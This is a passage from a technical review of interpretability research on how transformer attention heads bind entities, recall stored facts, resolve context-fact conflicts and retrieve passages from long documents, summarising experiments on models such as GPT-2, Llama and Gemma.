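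Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose that the model solves this problem in two steps. While it reads the list, it stores a pointer to "Tim" at "tea". When "tea" appears again in the question, the model finds the earlier "tea" and copies the pointer. The last token then uses the pointer to attend to "Tim".

A model could also store the name itself at "tea" and return it without a pointer. To test this, they gave the donor prompt an answer absent from the original, such as "cod". If the vector already contained the answer, the model should output "cod". It didn't when they replaced the vector just before retrieval, but it did when they replaced it one layer later. The vector therefore contained a pointer first and the word itself only afterwards.

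They also blocked attention between particular tokens. When the answer came first in its group, stopping the question's key word from attending to its earlier occurrence and the token after it reduced accuracy to 6%. When the answer came later, accuracy was still 90% even after they stopped the key word from attending to any of the listed items. The lexical mechanism can thus use the word in the question directly, while the reflexive mechanism first has to find that word in the list.

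### A formula that combines the mechanisms

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then tried to predict the model's answers from the three mechanisms together. Suppose the donor's vector points to group P by position, group L by word and group R by direct pointer. Their formula gives the item in group i the score

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = L] + w_ref · [i = R]

where N is a bell curve centred on P, and each square bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. The width σ depends on P, and the lexical and reflexive weights depend on L and R. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

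They fitted these numbers to the results of 150 replacements for each of the 8,000 combinations of P, L and R. The table compares versions of the formula with Gemma-2 2B's output on a task about musicians.

| Version of the formula | Average similarity to the model's output |
|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 |
| All three, but with an exact position instead of a bell curve | 0.85 |
| The bell curve alone | 0.76 |
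| The lexical and reflexive mechanisms alone | 0.67 |
| An exact position alone | 0.44 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.50 |

The paper's claim of 95% agreement comes from a score of 0.95 for the similarity between two probability distributions (one minus their Jensen–Shannon divergence), not the share of answers the formula gets right. Treating all groups as equally likely scores 0.50 on this scale. The formula also predicts averages over many prompts, which vary less than the answers to single prompts.

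The version that uses only an exact position does worse than assigning equal probabilities, but the version that uses only a blurred position reaches 0.76, more than the other two mechanisms reach together. The results are therefore stronger evidence against exact positions than against the use of position in general.

### From the whole vector to single heads

Replacing the last token's residual vector changes the queries of all the heads in later layers at that token, so the experiment can't show how any one head finds its match. Some heads might match only positions and others only words, or each head might use both. Either arrangement could produce the mixture that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found.

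In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B lists of nine objects in nine boxes and studied the nine heads that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time. For each head, they compared how queries and keys vary together when a pair's order matches and when it doesn't, and did the same for words. Order usually took up two or three dimensions of the space in which the head compares queries and keys, and words took up nine or ten.

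Swapping only the order dimensions or only the word dimensions of two boxes' keys moved some of the head's attention to the other box. Swapping both moved most of it, and swapping random dimensions did almost nothing. A single head can therefore use both order and words. However, the experiment measured attention rather than the model's answers, and part of the heads' scores came from neither order nor words.

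A head adds the contributions from order and words when it scores a key. Suppose that, among 20 keys, a matching order adds 4 to the correct key's score and 3 to the score of each of its two neighbours, while the other keys score 0. With order alone, the correct key gets 49% of the weight. With a matching word alone, which adds 4 to the correct key only, it gets 74%. With both, it gets 98%, because the word widens the gap between the correct key's score and its neighbours' from 1 to 5.

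In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*, Oh and Demberg (2026) tested Feng and Steinhardt's suggestion that heads compare tags. In each prompt, they listed the contents of three boxes, swapped the contents of two, and asked what one of the boxes contained. In Gemma-2 9B, 38 of the 672 heads were enough to answer correctly 89% of the time, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size. Oh and Demberg shifted the tags in the queries, keys or both for one group of these heads, and measured how often the group's attention switched to the other pair.

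| Edit | Gemma-2 9B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| A random direction | 6% | 12% |
| Tags in the queries | 47% | 6% |
| Tags in the keys | 31% | 36% |
| Tags in both | 12% | 27% |

If heads compare tags, editing both the queries and the keys should leave attention nearly unchanged, because they match again. This happened in Gemma-2 9B but not in Llama. Oh and Demberg conclude that Llama relies more on information in the keys, but warn that their method could miss tags that aren't simple directions. The direct evidence that heads match tags is therefore good for Gemma but weak for Llama.

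Finding a tag in a vector doesn't show that a head uses it, either. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) trained classifiers to read characters' traits from the vectors of Qwen3-32B. The vectors at tokens describing one character also contained the previous character's trait. But to answer a question such as "Is anyone in the story tall?", the model used only the information at the tall character's own tokens.

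### Order of mention and model design

The positional mechanism could depend on a token's position, a name's place among the names, or a fact's place among the facts. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) compared the model's state after questions about texts like this with its average state for each place in a list. In each of three models, the state was closer to the average for the fact's place than to the average for the name's place in at least 96% of cases.

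Zhou also averaged the change in the last token's vector when a question switched from one fact to another. Adding this average to the last token's vector in a new prompt with four facts made the model answer with the intended fact in 84% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B, 54% for Gemma-3 4B and 36% for Llama-3.1 8B. Adding random vectors almost never did.

This is strong evidence that models can use order of mention, but weaker evidence about whether they also use words, because averaging over many sets of names removes most of what is specific to any one name. In Zhou's direct comparison, the person named in the question explained at most another 10% of the variation in the model's state, but a small part of that variation could still have a large effect on the answer.

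Zhou found that the vectors for later facts lie closer together, and suggests that this explains the blur in the middle of long lists. This crowding might also limit how many pairs a model can handle. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, found that recall in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters fell more than halfway to chance with three to six pairs. Recall in Qwen2.5-7B didn't fall that far until there were 16 pairs. They didn't establish that crowding caused these drops.

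The mixture of mechanisms also depends on the model's design. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the replacement test on 22 models. The positional mechanism was the most common of the three in all 13 models that use the same kind of rotary position encoding in every layer. The lexical or reflexive mechanism was most common in the nine that vary the encoding between layers or omit it from some. Of the answers that fitted one of the three mechanisms, the positional mechanism accounted for 65% in Qwen2.5-72B and 22% in Gemma-4 2B.

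These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra compared three models with 665 million parameters and the same training settings. The ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive ones was 0.30 with full attention and rotary encoding in every layer. It was 0.40 when half of the layers could attend only to nearby tokens, and 0.14 when half were limited in this way and the layers with full attention had no position encoding. The change in encoding seems to cause the shift towards lexical and reflexive answers, but they had only one model of each design and tested them on one task. That task favours lexical answers, which is probably why the ratio was below 1 even in the model with rotary encoding and full attention throughout.

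Training data may also affect whether models use content or position. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) reports that text-only models linked shapes and colours by their shared position in a list, while models also trained on images did so by copying one item's content into the other's token.

### An address found by content

The positional mechanism is compatible with associative retrieval because it starts with a search by content, unlike a head that always reads the previous token. If Ann's clause moves from second place to fifth, a model using the positional mechanism still has to answer "Ann", so it must first use the word "pie" to find out which clause to read. This is like looking up a book's title in a library catalogue and then going to the shelf number. Gandikota and colleagues found binding heads and gaze heads in a vision-language model that split these two steps in a similar way.

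These results support associative retrieval by the model as a whole. They only partly support it for the heads that fetch the answer, because those heads' queries can combine a position in the list with the word from the question. The reflexive mechanism contains the clearest lookup by content, since the model has to match "tea" in the question to the earlier "tea" before it can use the pointer stored there.

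A head that matches items by order can also fail the way an associative memory does. Neighbouring positions have similar tags, so the best match scores only slightly higher than the next best, and the head confuses neighbouring items. A Hopfield network makes the same kind of error when its stored patterns are too similar, but any system that counts imprecisely would too.

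## Heads that recall facts stored in the weights

When a prompt contains "Ann loves pie", the pairing is in the text. When a model continues "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", it has to get the pairing from its weights, because "Apple" isn't in the prompt and no head can attend to it.

A transformer therefore draws on two memories. One is the context, which has an entry for each token, with keys and values computed afresh for each prompt. The other is the weights, which hold associations learned in training and don't change between prompts. The Hopfield reading of attention concerns the context, since it treats the keys of the visible tokens as the stored patterns, but factual recall needs the weights. If a head puts 95% of its attention on "Music", it has selected one entry in the context, but that doesn't explain how "Apple" got into the vector it returns.

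The association could be in a feed-forward layer. Leaving out bias terms, such a layer computes

Σⱼ σ(kⱼ · x) vⱼ

where x is the token's vector, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and training sets the vectors kⱼ and vⱼ. This resembles attention over a fixed list of keys and values, except that no softmax makes the entries compete. The association could also be in a head's output-value circuit, as a matrix that turns the vector for "Beats Music" into the direction for "Apple". The matrices of an induction circuit, by contrast, only link each token with itself.

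### Following a fact through GPT-2

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied about 1,200 prompts of this kind in each of two models. These were the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, and GPT-J, which has 28. They used only prompts that the model completed correctly, and described recall in three steps:

1. Early feed-forward layers add many facts about the subject to the vector at its last token, here "Music". The causal mask hides the rest of the prompt from this token, so the layers can't pick out the relevant fact.
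2. Information about the relation, here ownership, reaches the last token of the prompt.
3. In later layers, attribute-extraction heads at the last token read the subject's vector and write the requested attribute.

To find the layers where information reaches the last token, they blocked that token's attention to chosen tokens in every head of nine consecutive layers in GPT-2 or five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35 to 45%, and this drop occurred in earlier layers.

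Part of this damage comes from the attention sink. Many prompts begin with the subject, so blocking it also hides the first token. When Geva and colleagues left the first token visible, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%.

They tested the enrichment step by converting the subject's vector into a ranking of the vocabulary, using the matrix that produces the model's predictions. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens occurred in Wikipedia passages about the subject, compared with about 4% when the ranking came from the average of the subject's word embeddings. Zeroing ten consecutive early feed-forward layers at the subject token cut the share by about 88%, while zeroing attention layers cut it by less than 30%.

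For the last step, they converted each attention layer's output at the last token in the same way and counted an extraction if the top token was the model's final answer. The table shows the share of prompts with an extraction in at least one layer.

| Tokens hidden from the last token | GPT-2 | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| The subject | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Everything outside the subject | 31.5% | 45.6% |
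| Everything except itself and the subject's last token | 44.4% | 34.8% |
| Everything except the first token | 0% | 0% |

The same count for feed-forward layers, with nothing hidden, was 31.3% in GPT-2 and 41.0% in GPT-J. The answer therefore appears more often in attention layers, but not only there.

The heads do more than copy the subject's most prominent attribute. When an extraction occurred in GPT-2, the answer's average rank in the subject's vector was about 1,000, although a few very low-ranked answers could account for much of that average. Extraction also depends on enrichment, since giving the attention layers the subject's early-layer vectors lowered the extraction rate by up to half.

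These results come from interventions on trained models, so they are good evidence that the answer depends on reading the subject. In the 30% of prompts where an attention layer still produced the answer without access to the subject, subject information may have reached the relation tokens earlier, or the relation alone may have been enough to produce the right answer.

### Associations in the value and output matrices

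A head's weights can show whether it stores an association itself. If e_t is the embedding of token t, then

e_aᵀ W_O W_V e_t

estimates how much the head raises the score of token a when it reads token t. Geva and colleagues computed this for every pair of tokens. In 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, they found a head for which the answer was among the top ten tokens promoted by some part of the subject's name. A layer of GPT-2 has 25 heads, so a three-token subject gives 750 places in such lists. In a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, random lists would contain the answer less than 2% of the time.

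The matches in GPT-2 involved 150 of its 1,200 heads. Seven heads extracted the answer for at least 10% of the prompts, and their matrices contained hundreds of associations, such as "Finland" with "Finnish", "Chicago" with "Illinois" and "Korea" with "Seoul". Another head linked "iPod" with "Apple".

Some of the associations are closer to guesses than facts. One of the seven heads links "Hiro" with "Japanese", "oglu" with "Turkish" and "Sven" with "Swedish", "Norwegian" and "Danish". Such a head could help the model name a person's country correctly even when it has stored nothing about that person.

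The calculation also uses plain embeddings, whereas a real head reads a subject vector that earlier layers have enriched. For most extractions, it showed no association in the head. In those cases, the head may only pass on what the feed-forward layers had already written. Geva and colleagues didn't remove individual associations from the matrices, so this part of their evidence shows what the weights contain but not how much the model relies on it.

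A head's query affects only how much the head reads from each token. The relation in a question can therefore make a head attend more or less to "Colosseum", but it can't make the same head write the country for one question and the architect for another. Choosing between attributes has to involve several heads or other parts of the network.

### Adding partial answers

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, examined how the model makes this choice, mainly in Pythia-2.8b. A head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it reads, so they could split its effect on an answer's score into a part from the subject and a part from the relation. They called a head a subject head if the subject's part was more than ten times the relation's, on average over prompts with the same relation, a relation head if the reverse held, and a mixed head otherwise.

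For a given subject, subject heads write the same attributes whichever relation the prompt specifies. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises the score of "basketball". It retrieves no sport for Stephen Hawking, so its output does depend on the subject. Relation heads raise the scores of many answers of the right kind, such as a list of countries, and their output hardly depends on the subject. When Chughtai and colleagues patched the strongest relation heads, performance didn't fall on average, which is what one would expect if these heads carry no information specific to the subject.

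Mixed heads do both, and they tend to favour the correct answer even when they read the relation tokens, because some information about the subject has already moved there. This supports one of the two explanations for the extractions that survived when Geva and colleagues hid the subject. The feed-forward layers at the last token raise many answers of the right kind without favouring the correct one.

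An invented example shows how these contributions add up for "The Colosseum is in the country of".

| Contribution | Italy | Rome | Spain | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the subject | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| From the relation | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Probability after the softmax | 81% | 11% | 4% | 4% |

The subject's contribution alone would leave Italy and Rome tied, and the relation's contribution alone would leave three countries tied. With both contributions, Italy scores highest because it is the only token in both tied groups.

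The additive account differs from retrieving one stored item. In a Hopfield network, the stored patterns compete inside the memory, and a successful update returns one of them. A memory of facts built this way would hold a record that the Colosseum is in Italy and find it with a key that combines the subject (the Colosseum) and the relation (its country). In the additive account, no component needs to hold that record or match that key, and the partial answers compete only in the final softmax over the vocabulary.

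The errors also fit the additive account. Other attributes of the subject and other answers of the right kind both rank high in the model's predictions. Retrieving a similar building's record instead of the Colosseum's might produce that building's country, but it would not explain the answer "Rome".

A single subject head can still work like a small lookup table that maps athletes to their sports, but addition rules out the stronger claim that one head finds the complete fact. The evidence comes mostly from measuring each component's direct effect in a trained model on a small handwritten set of prompts. Removing subject and relation heads separately would show how much each group matters.

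Chughtai and colleagues also suggest an explanation for the "reversal curse", in which models trained on "A is B" fail to learn that "B is A". A head that reads A and writes B cannot read B and write A. They describe their evidence for this as indirect. A Hopfield network that stored A and B as halves of one pattern could complete the pattern from either half, so the curse is another sign that these associations work in one direction.

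### An additive score for Llama-3

Choraria and colleagues interpret this kind of addition as associative retrieval. In their theory, context and query each contribute to a memory's score before a softmax selects among the memories. To apply it to Llama-3-8B, they took the memories to be the vectors ζ_a that the model uses to score each possible next token a. The score is

r_a = ζ_a · q + λ ζ_a · c

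Here q is the model's hidden state for a question without examples, and c is the average change in the hidden state when examples precede the question. The number λ sets the strength of the context.

This score reached about 86% accuracy in classifying film reviews as positive or negative with the best settings, compared with about 95% for the model with examples in its prompt. On factual questions, computing c from correct examples favoured the right answer, while computing it from deliberately wrong examples shifted probability to other answers.

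These results show that a fixed vector can capture much of what the examples do. They are weak evidence for associative retrieval, because the score equals the dot product of ζ_a with q + λc, which amounts to adding a vector to the hidden state and reading off the prediction as usual. Every language model ends with a softmax over such dot products, so the ζ vectors in any language model could be called memories in the same sense.

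Choraria and colleagues also left out competition between similar memories and feedback from retrieval to context, the two parts of their theory that would have distinguished it. They fitted a simplified score to hidden states that the model's heads had already produced, and didn't test the heads themselves.

### When the context contradicts a fact

A prompt can contradict a fact stored in the weights. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Copying from the context gives "Google", and recalling the fact gives "Apple". GPT-2 small ranked the context's answer above the recalled fact in 96% of 10,000 prompts, and Pythia-6.9B did so in about 70%.

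They measured how much each head's output raised one answer's score relative to the other's. The table lists the main heads in GPT-2 small, with layers and heads numbered from zero.

| Favours | Heads (layer.head) | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| The context's answer | 7.2 and 7.10 | 75% of layer 7's push towards the context |
| The context's answer | 9.6 and 9.9 | 65% of layer 9's push towards the context |
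| The context's answer | 10.0 and 10.10 | among the strongest in the network |
| The fact | 10.7 | 33% of the whole network's push towards the fact |
| The fact | 11.10 | 37% of the whole network's push towards the fact |

All of these heads attend mainly to "Google". Heads 10.7 and 11.10 favour the fact by lowering the score of "Google", and they support "Apple" less than the average head in their layers does. They resemble the heads with negative copying scores that Olsson and colleagues found. They find a token in the context and make the model less likely to repeat it. This helps the model choose the recalled fact over "Google", but there is no sign that these two heads recall the fact themselves.

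Removing both heads cut the share of factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Multiplying their attention to "Google" by five raised it to 50%. Ortu and colleagues multiplied the weights after the softmax, so a weight of 0.3 would become 1.5, although an ordinary head's weights can't exceed 1. The result shows that the heads favor factual answers, but the effect may be stronger than any they produce without intervention.

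Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the study in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*. They found that GPT-2 small failed to recall the fact in nearly half of the original prompts, and removed those prompts. The main findings held in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B. They then replaced the repeated statement with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", and counted GPT-2 small's answers with and without the fivefold increase.

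| Prompt | Attention to the context's answer | Fact | Context | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | normal | 304 | 5,794 | 0 |
| Repeated statement | five times higher | 2,722 | 3,177 | 199 |
| Question | normal | 2,158 | 2,171 | 0 |
| Question | five times higher | 2,751 | 175 | 1,403 |

The zeros are by design, because the test included only prompts that drew one of the two answers. Rewording the prompt increased factual answers nearly as much as changing the heads did, so the context's 96% win rate partly reflects GPT-2's tendency to repeat a sentence it has just read. With questions, the stronger attention reduced answers from the context by 1,996 but increased factual answers by only 593. The other 1,403 answers were neither. This is what one would expect if the heads suppress copying but don't supply the fact.

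Some answers that seemed to be recalled from the weights were already in the prompt. More than half of the original prompts were about vehicles or computers, and almost all of those asked which company makes a product. The product's name often contained the answer, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". Increasing the two heads' attention made the fact the more common answer only in these two categories and the internet and telecoms category. Geva and colleagues drew their prompts from the same collection, so some of the answers they saw extracted may also have been in the prompt.

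Llama-3.1-8B didn't clearly have the same specialised heads. Switching off its strongest context-favouring head, or multiplying the attention of two fact-favouring heads by five, raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. Dotsinski and colleagues couldn't tell whether Llama spreads this function over more heads or their method missed the important ones. Interventions have tested the competition between fact and context well in two older models, but the roles of particular heads may not carry over to newer ones.

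### Keywords as cues for memorised text

Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, tested keys and values in seven open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They paired factual prompts with prompts of the same length that had a different answer, and replaced the keys, the values or both in the first prompt with those from the second. When only the values were replaced, the models gave the second prompt's answer in 50% to 90% of cases. When only the keys were replaced, accuracy on the original fact was about 30 to 40%, but the models didn't switch to the other answer. When both were replaced, they switched every time.

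Dinh and colleagues conclude that keys index memories and values hold their content. The value result is consistent with this, and with the finding that a subject's vector carries facts about the subject. The other two results are weaker evidence. If every key and value comes from the second prompt, the last token can read almost nothing of the first, so a complete switch is nearly guaranteed. In a test of lookup, swapping the keys should redirect the answer to a predicted one, but here it only disrupted the answer. Dinh and colleagues also didn't single out particular heads, so the experiment can't show which ones performed a lookup.

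Their second experiment used books that the models can recite. They gave each model 512 tokens of a passage and checked whether it reproduced the next 40 tokens exactly. They then set the keys of the book's keywords to zero in a few selected heads. The keywords for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* included "alice", "dormouse" and "caterpillar". Recall fell more than when they zeroed the keys of random words, except in the two Llama 2 models, where there was little difference. When they zeroed the keywords' keys in every head of OLMo 2, recall dropped sharply, while zeroing the keys of random words had little effect.

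Here the two memories work together, because the keywords are in the context and the continuation is in the weights. The experiment intervenes on real models, so it is a test rather than a fit. But setting a key to zero gives its token a score of 0, which can be higher than the scores of the other keys, so this doesn't hide the token, contrary to what Dinh and colleagues assume. Random words from a novel also include many like "the" and "of", which carry little information about the passage. Comparing the keywords with equally rare words from the same passage would better show whether the keywords have a special role as cues.

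### Heads that form a query for another memory

If the continuation is stored in the weights, heads may only gather the cues while the feed-forward layers act as the memory. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) tested this idea in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* by training small transformers on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits. Random bits follow no rule, so a model can predict them only by memorising them.

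One experiment trained one-layer models on one set of sequences for 40,000 steps and then on a new set for another 40,000, by which time the models had forgotten the first set. The final attention weights were then combined with the feed-forward weights from just before the switch. Without further training, this hybrid predicted the first set better than chance. The feed-forward weights must therefore have held information about particular sequences in a form the later attention weights could still use. The reverse combination would show whether the old attention weights also held such information.

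A simple classifier given the heads' outputs could tell, with more than 80% accuracy, which of 1,000 new sequences the model was reading. When it was given the feed-forward layer's output instead, its accuracy stayed well below 50%. The models also learned the second set faster than the first. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this partly to heads that had learned a reusable way of representing any sequence.

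Each of these heads reads mainly from the same positions whatever the sequence, and so supplies certain bits to the feed-forward layer. It doesn't seem to match content. Nguyen and colleagues built a simplified model in which such heads send a short query to a modern Hopfield network, which stores the sequences and represents the feed-forward layer. The model learns new sequences faster after a switch.

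The models' capacity grew in proportion to their number of parameters, at about 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. Nguyen and colleagues cite *Understanding factual recall in transformers via associative memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) among earlier work that found linear growth. But capacity is a poor test of where a model stores its facts, because value matrices and feed-forward layers both gain parameters as a model grows.

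The hybrid experiment tests trained transformers, but the simplified Hopfield model shows only that the proposed mechanism could produce the same learning pattern. The one-layer design also favours the proposed division of labour, because the feed-forward layer comes after the only attention layer and no head can read what the feed-forward layer retrieves. GPT-2 has many attention layers after its early feed-forward layers, and some of their heads contain associations of their own. Nguyen and colleagues didn't exchange weights in their 12-layer models or test any language model, so forming queries may be only one of several ways that attention heads help large models recall facts.

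## Finding a passage in a long document

Lookup is harder in long documents than in short prompts because a head's attention is divided among more keys. By the formula from the opening section, a key needs a lead of 8.4 to get 90% of the weight with 512 tokens, and about 14 with 128,000. Each doubling of the text adds only 0.69 to the required lead, so length alone makes lookup only modestly harder for a head whose best match scores high.

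A single close competitor can reduce the right key's weight more than a great deal of extra text. Suppose the right key scores 14 and the other 127,999 keys score 0. If one competitor's score rises to 13, the right key's weight drops from 90% to 68%, because that competitor takes as much weight as about 442,000 tokens that score 0. In Llama-3.1-8B, according to *The First Drop of Ink* (2026), distractors easily mistaken for the relevant text receive between 60 and 2,980 times the weight of distractors that are easy to tell apart from it.

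Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid statements such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in longer texts and asked five small models for the code. With neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered at least 96% of questions correctly, even at 32,000 tokens. When the filler consisted of similar statements about codes, its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 tokens or more.

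Conflicting statements in the filler, rather than failed lookup, may explain much of that loss. Some filler statements gave the river a different code, and texts of 32,000 tokens contained about 50 of these on average. The question then had no single right answer, and even a perfect lookup would have found many equal matches. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens without such a conflict, the five models were 97 to 100% accurate. Every competing text of 4,096 tokens or more contained a conflict, so Liu couldn't measure the effect of similar statements about other things at those lengths.

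### How researchers identified retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, searched for the heads that retrieve a passage from a long text. They hid a sentence in an unrelated text of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and asked the model about that sentence. In one example, the hidden sentence recommended that people in San Francisco go to Dolores Park and "eat a sandwich".

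A head counted as copying a token if, when the model wrote that token in its answer, the head attended most to the same token in the hidden sentence. A head's retrieval score is the share of the hidden sentence that it copied, averaged over about 600 tests. Only 3 to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, the threshold for a retrieval head, and 45 to 73% scored zero. Further training hardly changed which heads were retrieval heads.

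Removing the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, pushed every model's score on the hidden-sentence test below 50 out of 100. Removing 50 random heads lowered scores much less. Models that lost only a few retrieval heads reproduced part of the sentence, while those that lost more gave fluent but wrong answers. When a model gave such an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, as expected if they had found no match.

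The retrieval score detects copying better than it detects search. Once the model has written "eat a", an induction head can match those words in the hidden sentence and copy "sandwich" without using the question. A head could therefore score 0.9 on a ten-token sentence by copying nine tokens after a different head had found the passage.

*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) made a stricter comparison, drawing its random heads from the same layers as the selected ones. The task was to retrieve the k-th record from the input. A Qwen model's accuracy was 10.9% after 128 selected heads were removed, compared with 98.1% after random heads were removed. This is strong evidence that the model depends on the selected heads, but the task identifies a record by its position, so it doesn't test matching by content.

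### What the heads match

In *HeadMem*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the search itself. They computed a document's keys before any question existed and computed the queries from the question alone. They left out the rotary position encoding, so the scores depended mainly on content. They then ranked heads by how much attention went from the question's tokens to the answer, and kept the top 16.

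When the 16 heads of Llama-3.1-8B selected 2,048 tokens from a 128,000-token document, the selection contained the answer for 80.9% of questions, compared with 69.3% for BM25, a standard keyword-search formula. These heads can therefore find a passage by content even when the model processes the document and the question separately.

Ma and colleagues next took question words that also appeared in the document and measured where the heads attended. The table shows the main pattern in each model.

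| Model | Token that receives the attention | 16 selected heads | Other heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | the one after a match | 8.99% | 0.38% |
| Mistral-7B | the one after a match | 3.78% | 0.19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | the matching token itself | 7.01% | 0.31% |

If attention were spread evenly, these positions would get about 0.05% of it. The heads in Llama and Mistral behave like induction heads, while those in Qwen2.5 behave like duplicate-token heads. The Qwen2.5 heads therefore read words that are already in the question, which can't supply the answer directly unless earlier layers have stored information about it at those positions. These heads might instead pass the position of the match to later heads, as in the alternative induction circuit that Olsson and colleagues saw in GPT-2, but Ma and colleagues didn't test this.

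The selection method probably favoured heads that match words. In most of the tasks used to rank the heads, words from the question appear close to the answer, so a head that matches words would attend to text near the answer and rank highly.

To test whether the models rely on these heads, Ma and colleagues zeroed the heads' outputs while the models answered questions about full documents of 32,000 tokens. For comparison, they zeroed random sets of heads with the same number in each layer.

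| Model | Heads removed | Score before | Score without selected heads | Median score without random heads | Random sets that did at least as much damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 82.5 | 54.4 | 79.3 | 3 of 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 82.5 | 7.1 | 48.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 71.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 | 0 of 23 |

The result for 16 heads in Llama doesn't establish whether the selected heads are uniquely important. The five most damaging random sets all contained head 8.9 or 8.11, which are in the same layer. Removing 8.9 alone lowered the score by 16.9 points, and removing 8.11 alone lowered it by 10.3. These heads may prepare information that the lookup needs, as previous-token heads do for induction, or they may matter for some other reason. The results for Qwen2.5 and for 64 heads in Llama are clearer. Ma and colleagues didn't ablate Mistral's heads, so there is evidence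 that those heads perform matching but not that the model depends on them.

### Reader heads in novels

Artificial questions could bring out behaviour that is rare in ordinary reading, so Oskin looked for similar heads as Mistral-7B processed the novels used for its census. These "reader heads" attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token, and copying what followed it helps predict the model's next token. Oskin chose 16 heads using one half of the text and 16 using the other. Thirteen heads were in both sets, all in layers 15 to 22, so the choice didn't depend much on the passages used.

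One simple way to choose among several earlier occurrences is to take the one with the longest run of matching words before it. The reader heads chose the same occurrence as this rule only 44% of the time on one half of the text and 51% on the other. Copying from the heads' choice improved the forecast by about 1.6 percentage points, compared with at most 0.96 for the best of four rules based on the text alone.

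In about a tenth of cases, the heads selected an occurrence that gave the right token but differed from the one selected by the longest-match rule. This occurrence usually shared no preceding word with the current passage. For example, the heads completed "to pay the" with "coach" from an earlier "to tell the coach" in the same scene. This suggests that the heads also match the scene or the person being discussed.

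These cases necessarily have little overlap in wording, because Oskin selected them for disagreeing with a rule that maximises overlap. Oskin didn't measure how common such occurrences were among all the candidates. The heads' better forecasts are therefore stronger evidence than the low overlap that the heads use more than the preceding words. However, half of the occurrences were no more than about 130 tokens back, so the result is only weak evidence about long documents.

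### Finding a passage by word or by description

Oskin tested longer distances by hiding a seven-digit code linked to a word such as "cat". One question named the word, and another used a description, such as "the pet", without repeating any content word from the passage. Three similar passages with other codes served as decoys. The table shows how often the models returned the right code.

| Question and distance to the passage | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
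|---|---|---|---|
| Description, 1,000 tokens | 95% | 89% | 99% |
| Description, 5,000 tokens | 63% | 44% | 84% |
| Description, 20,000 tokens | not tested | 17% | 75% |
| Description, 32,000 tokens (Mistral) or 128,000 (Llama) | 7–11% | 9–16% | 0% |
| Exact word, 32,000 tokens (Mistral) or 128,000 (Llama) | 89% | 94% | 94% |

The ranges cover prompts with and without a worked example. At the longest distances, the models still found the passage by its word, and they answered most of the descriptions correctly when the passage was near. They therefore failed at linking the description to the distant passage, rather than at accessing the passage or interpreting the description.

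When Oskin had the models name the described thing before answering, success rose from 11% to 69% in Mistral-7B and from 16% to 75% in Llama-3.1-8B. Given the correct name, Llama-3.1-8B found the code in all 59 cases. A model can thus turn a description into a word, placed near the question, and use that word to search the rest of the text.

Ma and colleagues found a related limit with chains of five statements, in which the first contains the value named in the question and each later one refers to the variable before it. The heads they selected never found all five, because the later statements share no word with the question. When the researchers added the missing statements to the selection, Llama's score at 128,000 tokens rose from 35.8 to 98.8, so the model could follow a chain that a single lookup couldn't collect.

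One possible reason descriptions fail in long documents is that the right key must outscore the others by a wider gap as the number of tokens grows. Suppose an exact word gives the right key a score of 14, a description gives it 9, and all other keys score 0. With 1,000 tokens, the right key gets 89% of the attention weight from the description. With 128,000 tokens, it gets only 6% from the description but still gets 90% from the exact word.

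This explanation is probably incomplete. Oskin also made the passage available just beyond the most recent 8,192 tokens, with fewer competing tokens than in the full document. Mistral-7B then found it by word in 24 of 25 cases but by description in only one, even though a description in the example above would still get about half of the weight among 8,192 tokens.

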